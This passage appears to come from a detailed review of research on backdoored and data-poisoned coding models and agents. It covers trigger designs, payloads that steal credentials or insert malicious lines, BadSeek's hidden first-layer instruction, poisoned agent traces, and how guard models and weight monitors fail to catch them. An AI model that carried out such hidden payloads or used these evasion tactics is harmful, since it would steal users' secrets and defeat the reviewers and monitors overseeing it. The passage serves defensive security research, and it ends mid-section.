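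Reinforcement learning hardly changed the behaviour that remained. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early in the task as possible, the largest model's rate of the behaviour rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 trials the increase could be chance.

The backdoors in the Qwen models seem to have weakened more than those in *Sleeper Agents*, which stayed largely intact. One possible reason is that the *Sleeper Agents* models already gave safe answers, so safety training changed them little, whereas the developer's training taught the Qwen models a new task and so changed them more.

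The hardened backdoor shows that an attacker can plan for this. The attacker knew what kind of tasks and harness the developer would use but had none of the developer's data, so they estimated the clean gradient from other programming tasks. Hardening made the backdoor stronger and turned the product of the gradients slightly positive.

These models were weak coding agents, however. The 7-billion-parameter models ended up solving 9% of the tasks in a standard benchmark. Installing the backdoor cut the largest model's score from 101 of 300 tasks to 20, so a developer who compared the backdoored model with the original would have noticed a problem.

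### Removal by a defender who doesn't know the trigger

A defender who knew the trigger could train the model to ignore it, but defenders usually don't know it. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) present a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. They found that a trigger shifts the model's activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another) in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. Their method looks for a single shift that makes the model misbehave on many prompts, trains the model to behave well despite that shift, and repeats both steps. It also trains the model on ordinary tasks to preserve its abilities.

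The researchers rebuilt the year-triggered code backdoor in Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and report that the method reduced its attack success rate from 47% to 0%. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, so they have to guess what the backdoor does. Someone worried about insecure code might not think to include commands that steal a token. The defence was also tested using a held-out 5% of the data collection used to build the backdoor, which a real defender wouldn't have.

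Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, assume the defender knows even less. The defender has only the downloaded weights and doesn't know the trigger, the payload, or how the attacker installed them. The researchers work at ServiceNow, a business-software company that also sells security products.

In this defence, the defender first installs a second backdoor with a trigger they choose. They then train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's unknown backdoor. Unlike training on ordinary clean examples, this training may activate some of the same internal mechanisms that the attacker's backdoor uses.

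Huang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They used general agents rather than coding agents, with tasks from a simulated environment that had tools for banking, office work and daily life. The triggers included the user's location, network address and language, and the payloads included deleting files, sending a file out and transferring money. The researchers also trained each model to announce that it had recognised a trigger before it acted. An attacker would be unlikely to want this, but it let the researchers measure recognition separately from the harmful action.

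They ran 115 experiments with different pairs of backdoors. The second backdoor failed to install in 15 of them. In the other 100, the first step alone had these effects on the original backdoor:

- In 56 cases it was gone.
- In 19 cases the model still recognised the old trigger but no longer carried out the old payload.
- In 10 cases it survived in part.
- In 15 cases it still worked.

Huang and colleagues call the 19 cases "rerouted" because the old trigger can now set off the defender's new payload, though it did so at least half the time in only 8 of them. The original payload had almost stopped in these 19 cases as well as in the 56, so the first step disabled the original attack about three-quarters of the time. That is better than the headline figure of 56% suggests, provided the defender's payload is harmless. In the experiments, that payload was another action from the same list,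 such as a money transfer.

The original attack never survived intact when both backdoors had the same type of trigger, such as a location. Huang and colleagues think the model had learned one general response to that type of trigger, and the second backdoor overwrote it. But a defender can't deliberately match the attacker's trigger type without knowing what it is.

The second step removed almost all of the backdoor behaviour that remained. The researchers tried two versions of it. In one, the model learned to just do the user's task when the known trigger appeared, and the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, the model learned to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the harmful action, and the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. These counts overstate the second step's effect on a working backdoor, because the first step had already disabled the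 original backdoor in many of the runs.

After the refusal training, the models still recognised the known trigger every time but no longer acted on it. When Huang and colleagues examined the activations of one treated model, they also found traces of the attacker's trigger in its middle layers, even though its answers were normal. Low attack success therefore doesn't prove that the association has gone from the weights, and further training may be able to restore the behaviour.

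An attacker can make removal harder by installing several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, the first step removed only 28 of 78 backdoors (36%), but the second step still cleared the original backdoors in 19 of 21 cases. In a separate test, the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and trained against it directly. This also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors, though in one case a money transfer triggered by French still worked every time.

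The treatment only slightly reduced ordinary performance. The untreated model completed 50% to 69% of its normal tasks, depending on the type of task, and the simpler version of the second step lowered success by about four percentage points. Each round of training ran on a single high-end graphics processor. However, in two of seven test combinations, installing a backdoor at the study's default setting left the model able to complete almost no normal tasks. A defender who installs one would therefore need to test the model's ordinary abilities afterwards.

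Checking whether the treatment worked is harder, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't test for the original backdoor. Huang and colleagues could, because they had installed it. All their results come from one model and one simulated environment, and unlike Zhan and colleagues, they did not optimise their backdoors to survive later training. Durability may also depend on details that neither attackers nor defenders would think to check. Five of the most persistent backdoors were trained on examples written by one language model. When the researchers rebuilt them with examples from another, the new versions worked just as well at first, but later training erased four of the five.

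## Models that insert malicious lines into working code

An exploitable flaw helps an attacker only if someone deploys the code and the attacker then finds the running program. Three demonstrations published between 2024 and 2026 took a more direct approach, in which the model wrote a working program for the user's task but added lines the attacker had chosen.

### Matching the payload to the user

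Malicious lines are easier to recognise than a vulnerability, and one person who recognises them can warn the model's other users. Wu and Sang (2024), in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger*, therefore propose a backdoored model that chooses its payload according to how well the user can read code. It gives malicious lines to users who can't read code, a vulnerability to users with some programming skill, and clean code to experts.

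The model would have to estimate the user's skill from the request. For example, someone who asks for "a program that sorts my photos" is less likely to check the answer than someone who specifies a data structure and a maximum running time.

Wu and Sang describe the attacker's aim with a formula. Let $A(s)$ be the threat posed by a piece of code $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $D(s,C)$ be the probability that a user with skill $C$ notices it. The attacker also sets a limit $\kappa$ on the acceptable risk of discovery. A lower limit means a longer average time $T(\kappa)$ before someone exposes the model. The attacker wants the model to write code for which the following is as large as possible on average:

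$$A(s)\,\bigl(\kappa - D(s,C)\bigr)\,T(\kappa).$$

The middle factor turns negative when the risk of discovery exceeds the limit, so an attack on a careful reader counts as a loss. Suppose the limit is 0.3, the malicious lines have a threat of 0.9, and the vulnerability has a threat of 0.4. With some invented probabilities of discovery, the first two factors give these scores:

| User | Malicious lines | Vulnerability | Clean code |
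|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (notices 10% of malicious lines, 5% of vulnerabilities) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Some skill (60%, 20%) | −0.27 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Expert (95%, 70%) | −0.59 | −0.16 | 0 |

The best choice is different for each user, which is the behaviour that Wu and Sang want the model to learn.

Wu and Sang's experiments tested a much simpler backdoor. The trigger was a sentence at the end of the prompt saying that the user couldn't write code, so the model didn't have to infer the user's skill. The payloads were all directly malicious or disruptive. They created a file, started useless processes, uploaded the user's information, downloaded and ran another program, or did several of these. Wu and Sang did not test whether a model can estimate skill from ordinary requests, or whether it can switch to inserting a vulnerability for users of intermediate skill.

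Five open-weight models were fine-tuned on 17,997 Python examples, at poison rates from 1% to 100%, and tested on the 164 problems in HumanEval. An attack succeeded if the answer contained the malicious code. At a poison rate of 20%, most of the models inserted the code in every answer when the trigger was present. None inserted it without the trigger at any poison rate.

At a poison rate of 5%, attack success depended on the model and the length of the payload. The table gives success rates in per cent.

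| Model (parameters) | 38 characters | 288 characters | 732 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.44 | 12.20 | 7.32 |
| StarCoder2 (7 billion) | 99.39 | 91.46 | 93.29 |
| StarCoder2 (15 billion) | 75.00 | 55.49 | 54.88 |
| LlamaCode (7 billion) | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| DeepSeek (6.7 billion) | 95.12 | 93.90 | 70.73 |

A poison rate of 5% is about 900 examples, and 20% is about 3,600. An attacker who publishes a modified checkpoint can easily train it on that many, but one who only posts poisoned data online can't be sure that many will end up in a model's training data.

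Wu and Sang therefore tried much lower poisoning rates, with a payload that searches the user's machine for training data and poisons it, so that the next model trained there would be worse. With 0.3% of the examples poisoned, or about 54, DeepSeek produced the payload in 4.33% of its answers to prompts containing the trigger, and the other four models never did. At 1%, DeepSeek reached 57.74% and LlamaCode 46.22%, but the three StarCoder2 models stayed below 7%. Their claim that 50 samples can pollute a user's entire data set therefore rests on one model that rarely produced the payload. But a payload that spreads this way needs to run only once, and a user who repeated the trigger in every request would probably receive it within a few dozen requests.

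The payload did not stop the programs from working. At the 20% poison rate, the backdoored DeepSeek model solved 58.54% of the problems with the trigger and 51.22% without it. The original model solved 57.32% without the trigger but only 4.27% with it, so the backdoored model would have looked better on requests that included the trigger. The original perhaps scored so low because the trigger sentence describes the user as a beginner, and the model responded with something other than a plain program.

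Two further experiments come closer to the original proposal. In one, Wu and Sang gave a model up to five triggers, each with its own payload, and the average success rate was at least 99.39% in all three models tested, so one model can hold a separate payload for each kind of user. In the other, they trained models on up to ten rewordings of the trigger sentence and tested them on five new ones. The attack worked better when the model had seen more rewordings during training. The model had learned something about the sentence's meaning, but that is still far from judging a person's skill by how they describe a task.

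### A hidden instruction in the first layer

Wu and Sang trained their models on examples of malicious answers. In February 2025, a developer called sshh12 showed in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* that an attacker can backdoor a model without such examples. The resulting model, BadSeek, is a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. When it writes a web page, it adds a reference to a script on the attacker's domain.

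A language model converts its input into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each later layer receives only the previous layer's output, not the original text. If the first layer's output matches what different instructions would have produced, the rest of the model will follow those instructions instead.

The instructions in question are the system prompt, the standing text that a developer or harness places before the user's request. sshh12 wrote pairs of system prompts. The first prompt in each pair, $s$, was ordinary, and the second, $s^*$, also asked for a reference to the attacker's domain. He ran the second prompt through the original first layer, $f_1$, and recorded the output. He then trained a modified first layer, $f_1'$, to produce nearly the same output from the ordinary prompt:

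$$f_1'(s) \approx f_1(s^*).$$

The training left all the other layers unchanged because they could already follow an instruction to include a script. It used fewer than 100 examples of system prompts and took 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

The effect resembles hidden instructions in a customised assistant, but here the instruction is in the model's weights, so a developer who runs the model with their own system prompt and checks that prompt will find nothing wrong with it.

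The added reference makes a visitor's browser fetch a script from the attacker's server and run it as part of the page. The script may be able to read the visitor's access tokens, depending on how the site stores them. The attacker can also change the script at any time, so it could be harmless when someone reviews the page and become malicious later.

sshh12 gives no attack success rate or false-trigger rate. His claim that BadSeek otherwise behaves like the original model is plausible, since most of the weights are the same, but he reports no measurements to support it. BadSeek also has a weakness that a real attacker would want to fix. When someone asks what its instructions are, it reveals the hidden one. sshh12 thinks that further training could easily remove this.

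A defender could compare BadSeek's weights with the original model's and see that someone had changed the first layer. But the differences are small and very numerous, and sshh12 could not tell from a plot of them what the change was for. An attacker could explain them as a small improvement or as rounding errors from compressing the model. If the organisation that trained the model built in the backdoor, it may never release a clean version for comparison.

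Researchers have since made some progress in interpreting weight differences. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) break the change in each weight matrix into directions and pick out the strongest. They found that these directions correspond to newly acquired behaviours, and that a monitor can track activity along them while the model runs. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates the strongest directions into words or word fragments, which could reveal a backdoor before anyone has found the trigger. sshh12's view that nobody can interpret a weight difference is therefore now too pessimistic, although both methods need a version of the model from before the change.

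Comparing a model's weights with the original also does not reveal a backdoor if the attacker leaves those weights unchanged. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) demonstrates this with a sparse autoencoder, an add-on that researchers use to interpret a model's activations. In some set-ups, the autoencoder passes its reconstruction of those activations back into the model. The attack changed only the part that does the reconstruction, and the model then inserted code when a trigger appeared.

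### The repository as a trigger

BadSeek adds its script to web pages for all its users. An attacker who wants to reach a particular project can use the project as the trigger. Schuster and colleagues did this in 2020 with textual fingerprints such as an author line. Mada (2026), in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, used the broader context of a repository, including its file paths and coding style. Mada works at AISLE, which has a commercial interest in the danger he describes because it sells security products, including a platform that can run open-weight models on a customer's own machines.

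Mada altered five open-weight models: two Qwen coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Cohere's North-Mini-Code-1.0 and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Each was meant to repair security bugs correctly in any project, but to add one extra line if the code came from the Linux kernel.

The added line only wrote a message containing the word "Hacked" to the kernel's log. The test therefore shows that a model can learn when to add a line, but not that it can write a working attack on the kernel.

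Most of the models trained on 2,500 examples, of which 802 (32%) were kernel repairs with the marker. The clean examples matter just as much for this kind of trigger, because a model trained only on marked kernel repairs and clean Python might learn to add the marker to any program written in C, the kernel's main language. Mada therefore included the same bugs and repairs, without the marker, in other C projects and other operating systems' kernels. Training took 14 minutes for Granite, the smallest model, and a few hours for the larger Qwen model, at a cost of about $30.

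He then gave each model 941 repair tasks. For all five models, the marker appeared in all 613 tasks with kernel code and in none of the other 328. Every repair was also correct, judged by whether it matched the important lines of a reference solution. The unaltered models never produced the marker.

These results are unusually clean, and the test may have been easier than real kernel work. Mada kept only four files out of the training data, and 463 of the kernel tasks used them. The two examples he prints are short, generic functions labelled with real kernel paths. A model could do well on such tasks just by reading the path, and Mada doesn't report testing it without the path. The payload was also the same line every time. A real vulnerability would have to fit the function around it, which is harder to learn.

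An attacker who uses a repository trigger doesn't need to plant anything in the target project's files, because its developers supply the trigger every time they work. A general benchmark is unlikely to include the trigger. Defenders also have no fixed phrase to search for, although the target team can test the model on its own repository, as Mada recommends.

But a backdoor that activates every time is also easy to catch. If each patch contained the same unexplained line, a developer who questioned it in one patch could find it in all the others. In Wu and Sang's terms, the attacker gains more from each patch but the model doesn't survive as long. An attacker might therefore prefer a narrower trigger, such as one file in the repository, or a payload that appears only occasionally.

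### Whether a reviewer would notice

BadSeek's addition would probably be the hardest of the three to notice. Web pages often load scripts from other companies' servers, for example to count visitors or take payments, so a reviewer has to know which domains belong there. An attacker could register a domain that looks familiar. sshh12 suggests a payload could be as small as a one-character misspelling in a software package's name.

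A programmer should spot most of Wu and Sang's payloads, which sit at the top of the program and have nothing to do with the task. The longest would fill several lines. However, users trigger the backdoor by saying they can't write code, and they may have no colleague to review the program.

Mada's marker would be easy to notice in a normal review. A repair often changes only a few lines, so an unrelated one stands out, especially one containing the word "Hacked". Mada says the marker reads like a stray debugging message because it appears a median of four lines into the function and never on the first line. In one of his two printed examples, though, it is the function's first statement. A less obvious message might pass as a leftover from testing, but a line that gave an attacker access would have to do more than write a message, so it might look more suspicious.

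These are only estimates, because none of the three demonstrations had a reviewer examine the generated code. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence, from a study in which 30 professional developers completed three short programming tasks. Ten used a poisoned tool that generated code from a description, ten used a poisoned completion tool, and ten had no tool. The payloads were flaws, such as a weak encryption mode or a fixed encryption key, rather than added malicious lines.

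Developers accepted the poisoned code in 70% to 90% of cases with the code-generation tool, depending on the flaw, and in 30% to 40% with the completion tool. In the database task, nine out of ten developers without a tool also wrote code that allowed SQL injection, so the poisoning did not cause all of the harm. The tool's effect is clearer for the weak encryption mode, which eight of the ten developers with the code-generation tool used, compared with one of the nine who finished the task without a tool.

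The results also cast some doubt on Wu and Sang's assumption that experts are the users to avoid. Eight of the 20 developers with a poisoned tool worked mainly in cybersecurity. Six of them accepted the weak encryption mode, compared with five of the other twelve. The numbers are too small to suggest that specialists are worse at spotting the flaw, but their expertise didn't protect them from one they should have known about. They might have been more suspicious of a line that uploads files.

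Developers who use coding agents have more code to check than the participants in that study. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 such developers in August and September 2026. Only 56% said they inspect the changed lines when they review an agent's code, and an addition like Mada's would be visible in those lines. About half (51%) found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. These figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how carefully they review. The sample also doesn't represent the profession.

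Some models write out their reasoning before they write code, so a reviewer can read the reasoning as well as the code. *AKRASIA* shows that this is a weak safeguard when an attacker has tampered with the prompt. The attacker's added instructions told five reasoning models to insert a payload after a trigger and not to mention the trigger in their reasoning. One payload installed a package that opened a reverse shell. Attack success, averaged over several kinds of trigger, ranged from 55.2% for GPT-5.5 to 90.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The paper's headline figure of 99.34% comes from multiple-choice questions. The payload also appeared without the trigger in 5.2% to 34.5% of tasks, often enough for a user to notice. The attack changes no weights, so it doesn't show whether a model with a trained backdoor would hide it the same way.

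Even a careful review may come too late because, as sshh12 points out, developers often run new code on their own machines or in a test environment before anyone reviews it. For example, a developer who opened a page written by BadSeek in a browser to check the layout would already have run the attacker's script. None of the demonstrations measured how often developers run code before review, or whether real developers would run the generated code at all. Wu and Sang ran the generated programs on a benchmark's tests, and Mada compared patches with reference solutions.

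## Agents trained to hand over credentials

A developer who runs generated code before reviewing it still has to start the program, but a harness can execute a tool call automatically. Researchers first planted backdoors that exploit this automatic execution in agents that browse websites, serve customers or manage files, and later in coding agents.

### Triggers in the request and in what the agent reads

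In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) separated these backdoors by how the trigger reaches the agent. In an active attack, the attacker types the trigger into a request. This requires access to an agent somebody else has deployed, such as a server-management agent that takes requests from outside the company. In a passive attack, the attacker plants the trigger in material that the agent reads while working for someone else.

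They tested one active attack and two passive ones:

- An agent on a Linux command line received the trigger in its request, then downloaded and ran a malicious program.
- A web-navigation agent met an invisible button on a page and clicked it.
- A shopping agent came across a certain product and bought it.

None of these payloads took credentials directly, though the downloaded program could have.

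Across three open-weight models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, the attack succeeded in 85% to 100% of tests on the command-line agent, 91% to 100% on web navigation and 94% to 100% on shopping. The agents never produced the payload without the trigger. The command-line success rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 test cases. If the trigger-free test was equally small, a backdoor that wrongly activated in 5% of ordinary tasks would have had more than a one-in-three chance of going undetected.

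The results also don't show whether a trigger works better in the request or in the surroundings, because the task and the payload changed along with its position. The share of training data that was poisoned is also unclear. Wang and colleagues write that they poisoned half of it, but they label the same runs as 100% poisoned in their results. When they lowered the share to 20%, the attack's success rate on the command line fell from 85% to 35% with one fine-tuning method and stayed at 100% with another. Further training on clean data left every success rate they measured at 90% or more.

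In the training example shown in the paper, the agent writes in its reasoning that it has detected the trigger, which would warn a defender who read it.

### Poisoned recordings of agents at work

The attacker in *BadAgent* has to persuade someone to use a tampered model. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to attack at an earlier stage. Most of these researchers work at ServiceNow, the software and security company where Huang and colleagues also work.

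Developers train agents on traces, which are recordings of what an agent saw and did at each step. Human demonstrations are expensive, so many developers have a strong "teacher" model do the tasks and train a cheaper "student" model on the recordings. An attacker can tamper with the recordings, the environments where the teacher works, or the model that the developer starts from.

Boisvert and colleagues tried all three on two standard benchmarks. τ-Bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and WebArena has agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites. The payload was a tool call that sent data to the attacker's server. The data were the customer's personal details in τ-Bench and the user's goal for the agent in WebArena. Neither is an access token, but an agent that can read a token could send it out with the same kind of call. The researchers had to add an action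 to WebArena that sends data to an outside address, so the attack depends on the agent having a way to do this.

In the simplest attack, the attacker poses as a supplier of training data. In each poisoned trace, a tool's reply contains a harmless-looking notice or a web page contains hidden text, and the agent then sends the data out. The attacker controls only these traces, which the developer mixes with clean ones.

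| Benchmark | Poisoned examples | Poison rate (share of clean corpus) | Triggered tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Customer service | 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| Customer service | 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
| Web | 225 | 0.5% | just above zero |
| Web | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

Because of the sharp jump between 80 and 100 examples, a developer who removes a few poisoned traces may disable the attack completely or achieve nothing, depending on whether the number left is below the threshold.

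Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes. The web figure of 225 examples is roughly comparable at best, because the leaks had just begun at that point and each example is one step of a task, much less than a whole document. The two benchmarks together agree better with that finding. The clean web corpus was about eleven times as large as the customer-service one, but a working backdoor needed only about two to six times as many poisoned examples. This fits the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

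Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned customer-service examples in the training data, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters leaked data in 47% of tasks, and the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters each did so in more than 99%.

The attack's success depended heavily on the wording of the trigger. On the web benchmark, at a poison rate of 5%, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with a readable 100-token passage about website accessibility, but only 8.4% of the time with a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length. Raising the poison rate to 25% increased the random string's success rate to 59.0%, but the agent then completed only 11.4% of its tasks, down from 21.6%. So an attacker does better with text that belongs on an ordinary page, which is also harder for a reviewer to spot.

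The backdoor also carried over to a different business. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the shop data, trained the 7-billion-parameter model on it, and tested the model on airline tasks. The model leaked data in 82% of them, compared with 1% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

A developer who trained a model on the poisoned data would see it improve and conclude that the data were good. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of customer-service tasks before training and 35.4% after training on data with 5% poison. That is slightly worse than the 41.7% it completed after clean training, although Boisvert and colleagues say that the poisoned models did their ordinary work as well as cleanly trained ones. The developer would not notice the difference, because they never see the clean version.

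A leak is easy to hide this way because it takes one extra step, after which the agent can finish the user's task. When the researchers instead trained a web agent to go to the attacker's website, the attack worked in 69% of tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of what users had asked for.

### Starting from a model that already has the backdoor

In the second attack, the attacker publishes a backdoored model and has no control over what the developer does with it. Boisvert and colleagues made such models by poisoning 50% of the customer-service data or 25% of the web data, then trained them further on clean examples. After training on up to 5,000 clean customer-service and tool-use examples, the agents still leaked data in more than 90% of triggered tasks. On the web benchmark the rate stayed at 100%, even though the clean training set was the original data with every poisoned example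 removed.

Reinforcement learning didn't stop the leaks either. The researchers rewarded a customer-service model trained on 5% poisoned data for completing 200 clean tasks. Its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but its leak rate barely changed, going from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on task completion, so an agent could leak a customer's address and still earn it.

Ordinary fine-tuning worked much better for Zhan and colleagues, removing most of their unhardened backdoor. The heavy poisoning here may partly explain the difference.

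### Poisoning the places where a teacher model works

The third attack is the most original, because the attacker never touches the training data or the model. They need control only of a web page or a tool that the teacher will visit while it records traces. It works as follows:

1. The attacker adds an instruction to the page or to the tool's reply. On the web, hidden text told AI agents to register their goal at a certain address before they could use the site. In customer service, a tool that appeared to keep compliance records demanded the customer's details.
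2. The teacher obeys and sends the data. The recording now contains the attacker's text followed by the leak.
3. The developer's filters keep the recording if the task looks successful. For the web data, one language model described what each recording had achieved and another discarded the poor ones, but 1,242 poisoned examples got through.
4. The student trains on the recordings and learns to send data out when it meets the same text.

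The poisoned examples made up 2.3% of the web data and 5% of the customer-service data. When the attacker's text was present, the trained students leaked data in 91.65% of web tasks and in every customer-service task.

That text is itself an instruction, so the student might be obeying it, as an untampered agent sometimes would. Boisvert and colleagues found that before the poisoned training, the same text worked on the students 41% of the time on the web and 17% of the time in customer service. Training therefore made an existing weakness much worse, but it is less certain how much of the increase came from the poison. The untrained web student could complete only 0.6% of its tasks, and a model that can barely use a browser may also fail to carry out a hostile instruction. It would have been fairer to compare the poisoned student with one trained on clean recordings.

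Developers have reason to trust recordings they collect themselves, and this attack exploits that trust. A hostile instruction normally affects one session, but in this attack it affects every agent trained on the recordings.

### What the guards caught

Boisvert and colleagues gave the poisoned data to four guard models, language models trained to flag harmful text. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of poisoned examples the guard flagged, and the second is the percentage of clean examples it flagged by mistake.

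| Guard model | Supplied traces, web | Supplied traces, customer service | Poisoned surroundings, web | Poisoned surroundings, customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11 / 0.06 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.19 / 0.62 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46 / 9.32 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

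The guards were nearly useless against supplied traces, where the trigger contains no instruction. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged clean customer-service data far more often than poisoned data because it reacts to the addresses and card numbers that such conversations normally contain. The only good result was AprielGuard's 69.3%, against an attack that leaves the hostile instruction in plain text.

Boisvert and colleagues argue that even this wouldn't be enough. AprielGuard would leave about 380 poisoned web examples, more than the 225 at which leaks began. But that threshold comes from the other attack, which used a different trigger, and at 225 the leaks were barely above zero. The researchers didn't train a model on the filtered data, so we don't know whether the attack survives this filter. Their case is stronger for customer service, where the best guard would leave 158 poisoned examples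 and throw away half the clean ones.

Two guards, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, also checked the agents' steps as they worked, and any flagged step ended the task. In customer service, the leak rate stayed at 100%. In web tasks, LlamaFirewall lowered the leak rate from 100% to 94% for supplied traces and from 92% to 85% for poisoned surroundings, and Granite Guardian did no better. The guards check each step separately, and sending a customer's details to a web address can be legitimate. To detect the leak, a guard would have to compare that step with the customer's request.

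The last defence was the weight-change monitor by Zhong and Raghunathan. It flagged every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks, so its alarms on web tasks could not separate triggered tasks from harmless ones. The monitor has to learn what normal activity looks like from sample data, and the samples differed too much from the agents' real work. It might do well with better samples, but a developer who has just downloaded a model may not have them.

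### Cheap demonstrations on coding agents

*Malice in Agentland* measured leaks over hundreds of tasks, none of which involved programming. In 2026, several people demonstrated attacks closer to the theft of a developer's credentials, but they usually measured much less.

The most complete example comes from ProjectDiscovery, a company that sells tools for finding vulnerabilities. In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb describes how the company altered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for under $50 and connected it to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. When a short greeting appeared, the model called a tool with the address of a file on GitHub. The file contained commands that contacted the researchers' server and uploaded secrets from the working directory. These were settings files, where many projects keep passwords and access tokens, and private keys for logging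 in to other machines. Developers usually keep those keys in their home directory, so the settings files would probably be the more valuable find.

According to this second-hand account, the trigger worked 100% of the time. The changes amounted to about 43 million parameters, or 0.6% of the model, and the backdoor was concentrated in the later layers. When the researchers set the changes in those layers to zero, the trigger still worked 77% of the time, which suggests that a defender couldn't remove the backdoor by cutting out one section of the model.

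Chaos Labs, which sells risk-management software, backdoored a model less than a tenth as large. Goldberg's *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B and running it in Pi, a harness that the company left unchanged. The trigger was a routine office request. In response, the model output instructions for the harness to collect passwords and other credentials, along with the session transcript, and send them to a placeholder address.

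Goldberg presents only a demonstration, with no number of trials, attack success rate or false-trigger rate, and writes that the model otherwise behaves "(relatively) normally". The only examples of ordinary prompts are two general-knowledge questions, which don't show whether the model could do any useful coding. The trigger is a routine request, so users will type it without any help from the attacker, but they'll expect an answer and the model makes the tool call instead.

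Goldberg imagines a company that runs models on its own machines, a common precaution to keep data private. This keeps prompts away from an outside provider, but the harness inside the company still holds credentials, and if the harness can reach the internet, the payload can too.

According to Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* ("Do you trust code from artificial intelligence?"), the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear needed even less effort: ten training examples, about an hour and less than $100. She first taught an open-weight model a new coding style, which it kept even when she told it to go back to the old one. She then taught it to write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands. The flaw appeared regularly, including in subject areas the examples hadn't covered, and larger models learned it more easily than small ones.

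Paxton-Fear's ten examples can't be compared directly with the 80 that barely worked in customer service, because the tasks differ. A model that regularly writes flawed code only has to learn to do so, while a backdoored model also has to learn when not to. Paxton-Fear's model stole no credentials, and it seems to have been poisoned without a backdoor, since Antipov describes no trigger. A developer who tested its code would therefore have a good chance of finding the flaw.

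A model by David Kaplan, who leads AI security at the company Origin, is closer to the other cases. Antipov reports that it leaked data through an email tool, without notifying the user, when it worked on drug development. The subject of the work was the trigger, so the people with the most valuable data would activate the backdoor by doing their jobs.

To address this kind of risk, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls for independent auditors and standards for recording where models come from. Semgrep sells tools that scan code, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the false alarms in *Malice in Agentland* are consistent with Semgrep's claim that no reliable test for tampering exists yet.

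### Payloads that the attacker can change after release

ProjectDiscovery's model had learned to fetch and run whatever file was at a particular address. The commands that stole the files were stored there, not in the model. An attacker can't alter a checkpoint after other people have downloaded it, but can replace the file at the address at any time. Every copy of the model will then fetch the new version when the trigger next appears.

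This gives the attacker several options that a fixed payload doesn't. Like BadSeek's script, the file can start out harmless and later upload tokens or open a reverse shell. An attacker who runs the server can send a malicious file to a particular company's network and a harmless one to everyone else. The attacker can also delete the file after a theft, so that investigators have an address but no commands to examine. The agents in *Malice in Agentland* learned during training which data to send and where, and the attacker couldn't change that afterwards.

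A model probably also learns an address more easily than a program, since most of Wu and Sang's models learned short payloads more reliably than long ones at a low poison rate.

Because the attacker can change the file that a suspicious command fetches, running the command on an isolated test machine shows a defender only what the file does that day. Similarly, an attack success rate can measure how often the model fetches the file, but not the harm, which depends on what the attacker puts there next.

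This flexibility creates a single point of failure, because the address is stored in the model's weights. If the hosting service removes the file, the payload stops working in every copy at once, and a company that blocks the site stops it in all of its own copies. The address will also appear in every victim's logs, so one victim can warn the others. Hosting the file on GitHub makes blocking harder, because developers need GitHub for their work and a network rule that allows it will normally allow the attacker's file too. If an attacker used their own domain and let the registration lapse, a stranger could register it and control the payload for every copy of the model still in use.

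## Kerkoporta: coding agents that run the payload themselves

The cheap demonstrations on coding agents included few measurements. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros and colleagues measured how often such an attack works in projects the model has never seen, using three harnesses developers already use. The researchers come from Northeastern University and Microsoft, which sells security products. They named the attack after a gate in the walls of Constantinople that, by one historian's account, stood open in 1453 and let Ottoman troops in.

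### From a file name to a command

In one Kerkoporta test, the user asks the agent only to list the files in a project and explain what they are for. The model calls a tool that lists the directory, and the trigger is in one of the file names, not in the user's prompt. The model then makes an extra tool call with the attacker's command. The harness executes this call like any other because it fits the tool's schema, and the agent can then continue explaining the files.

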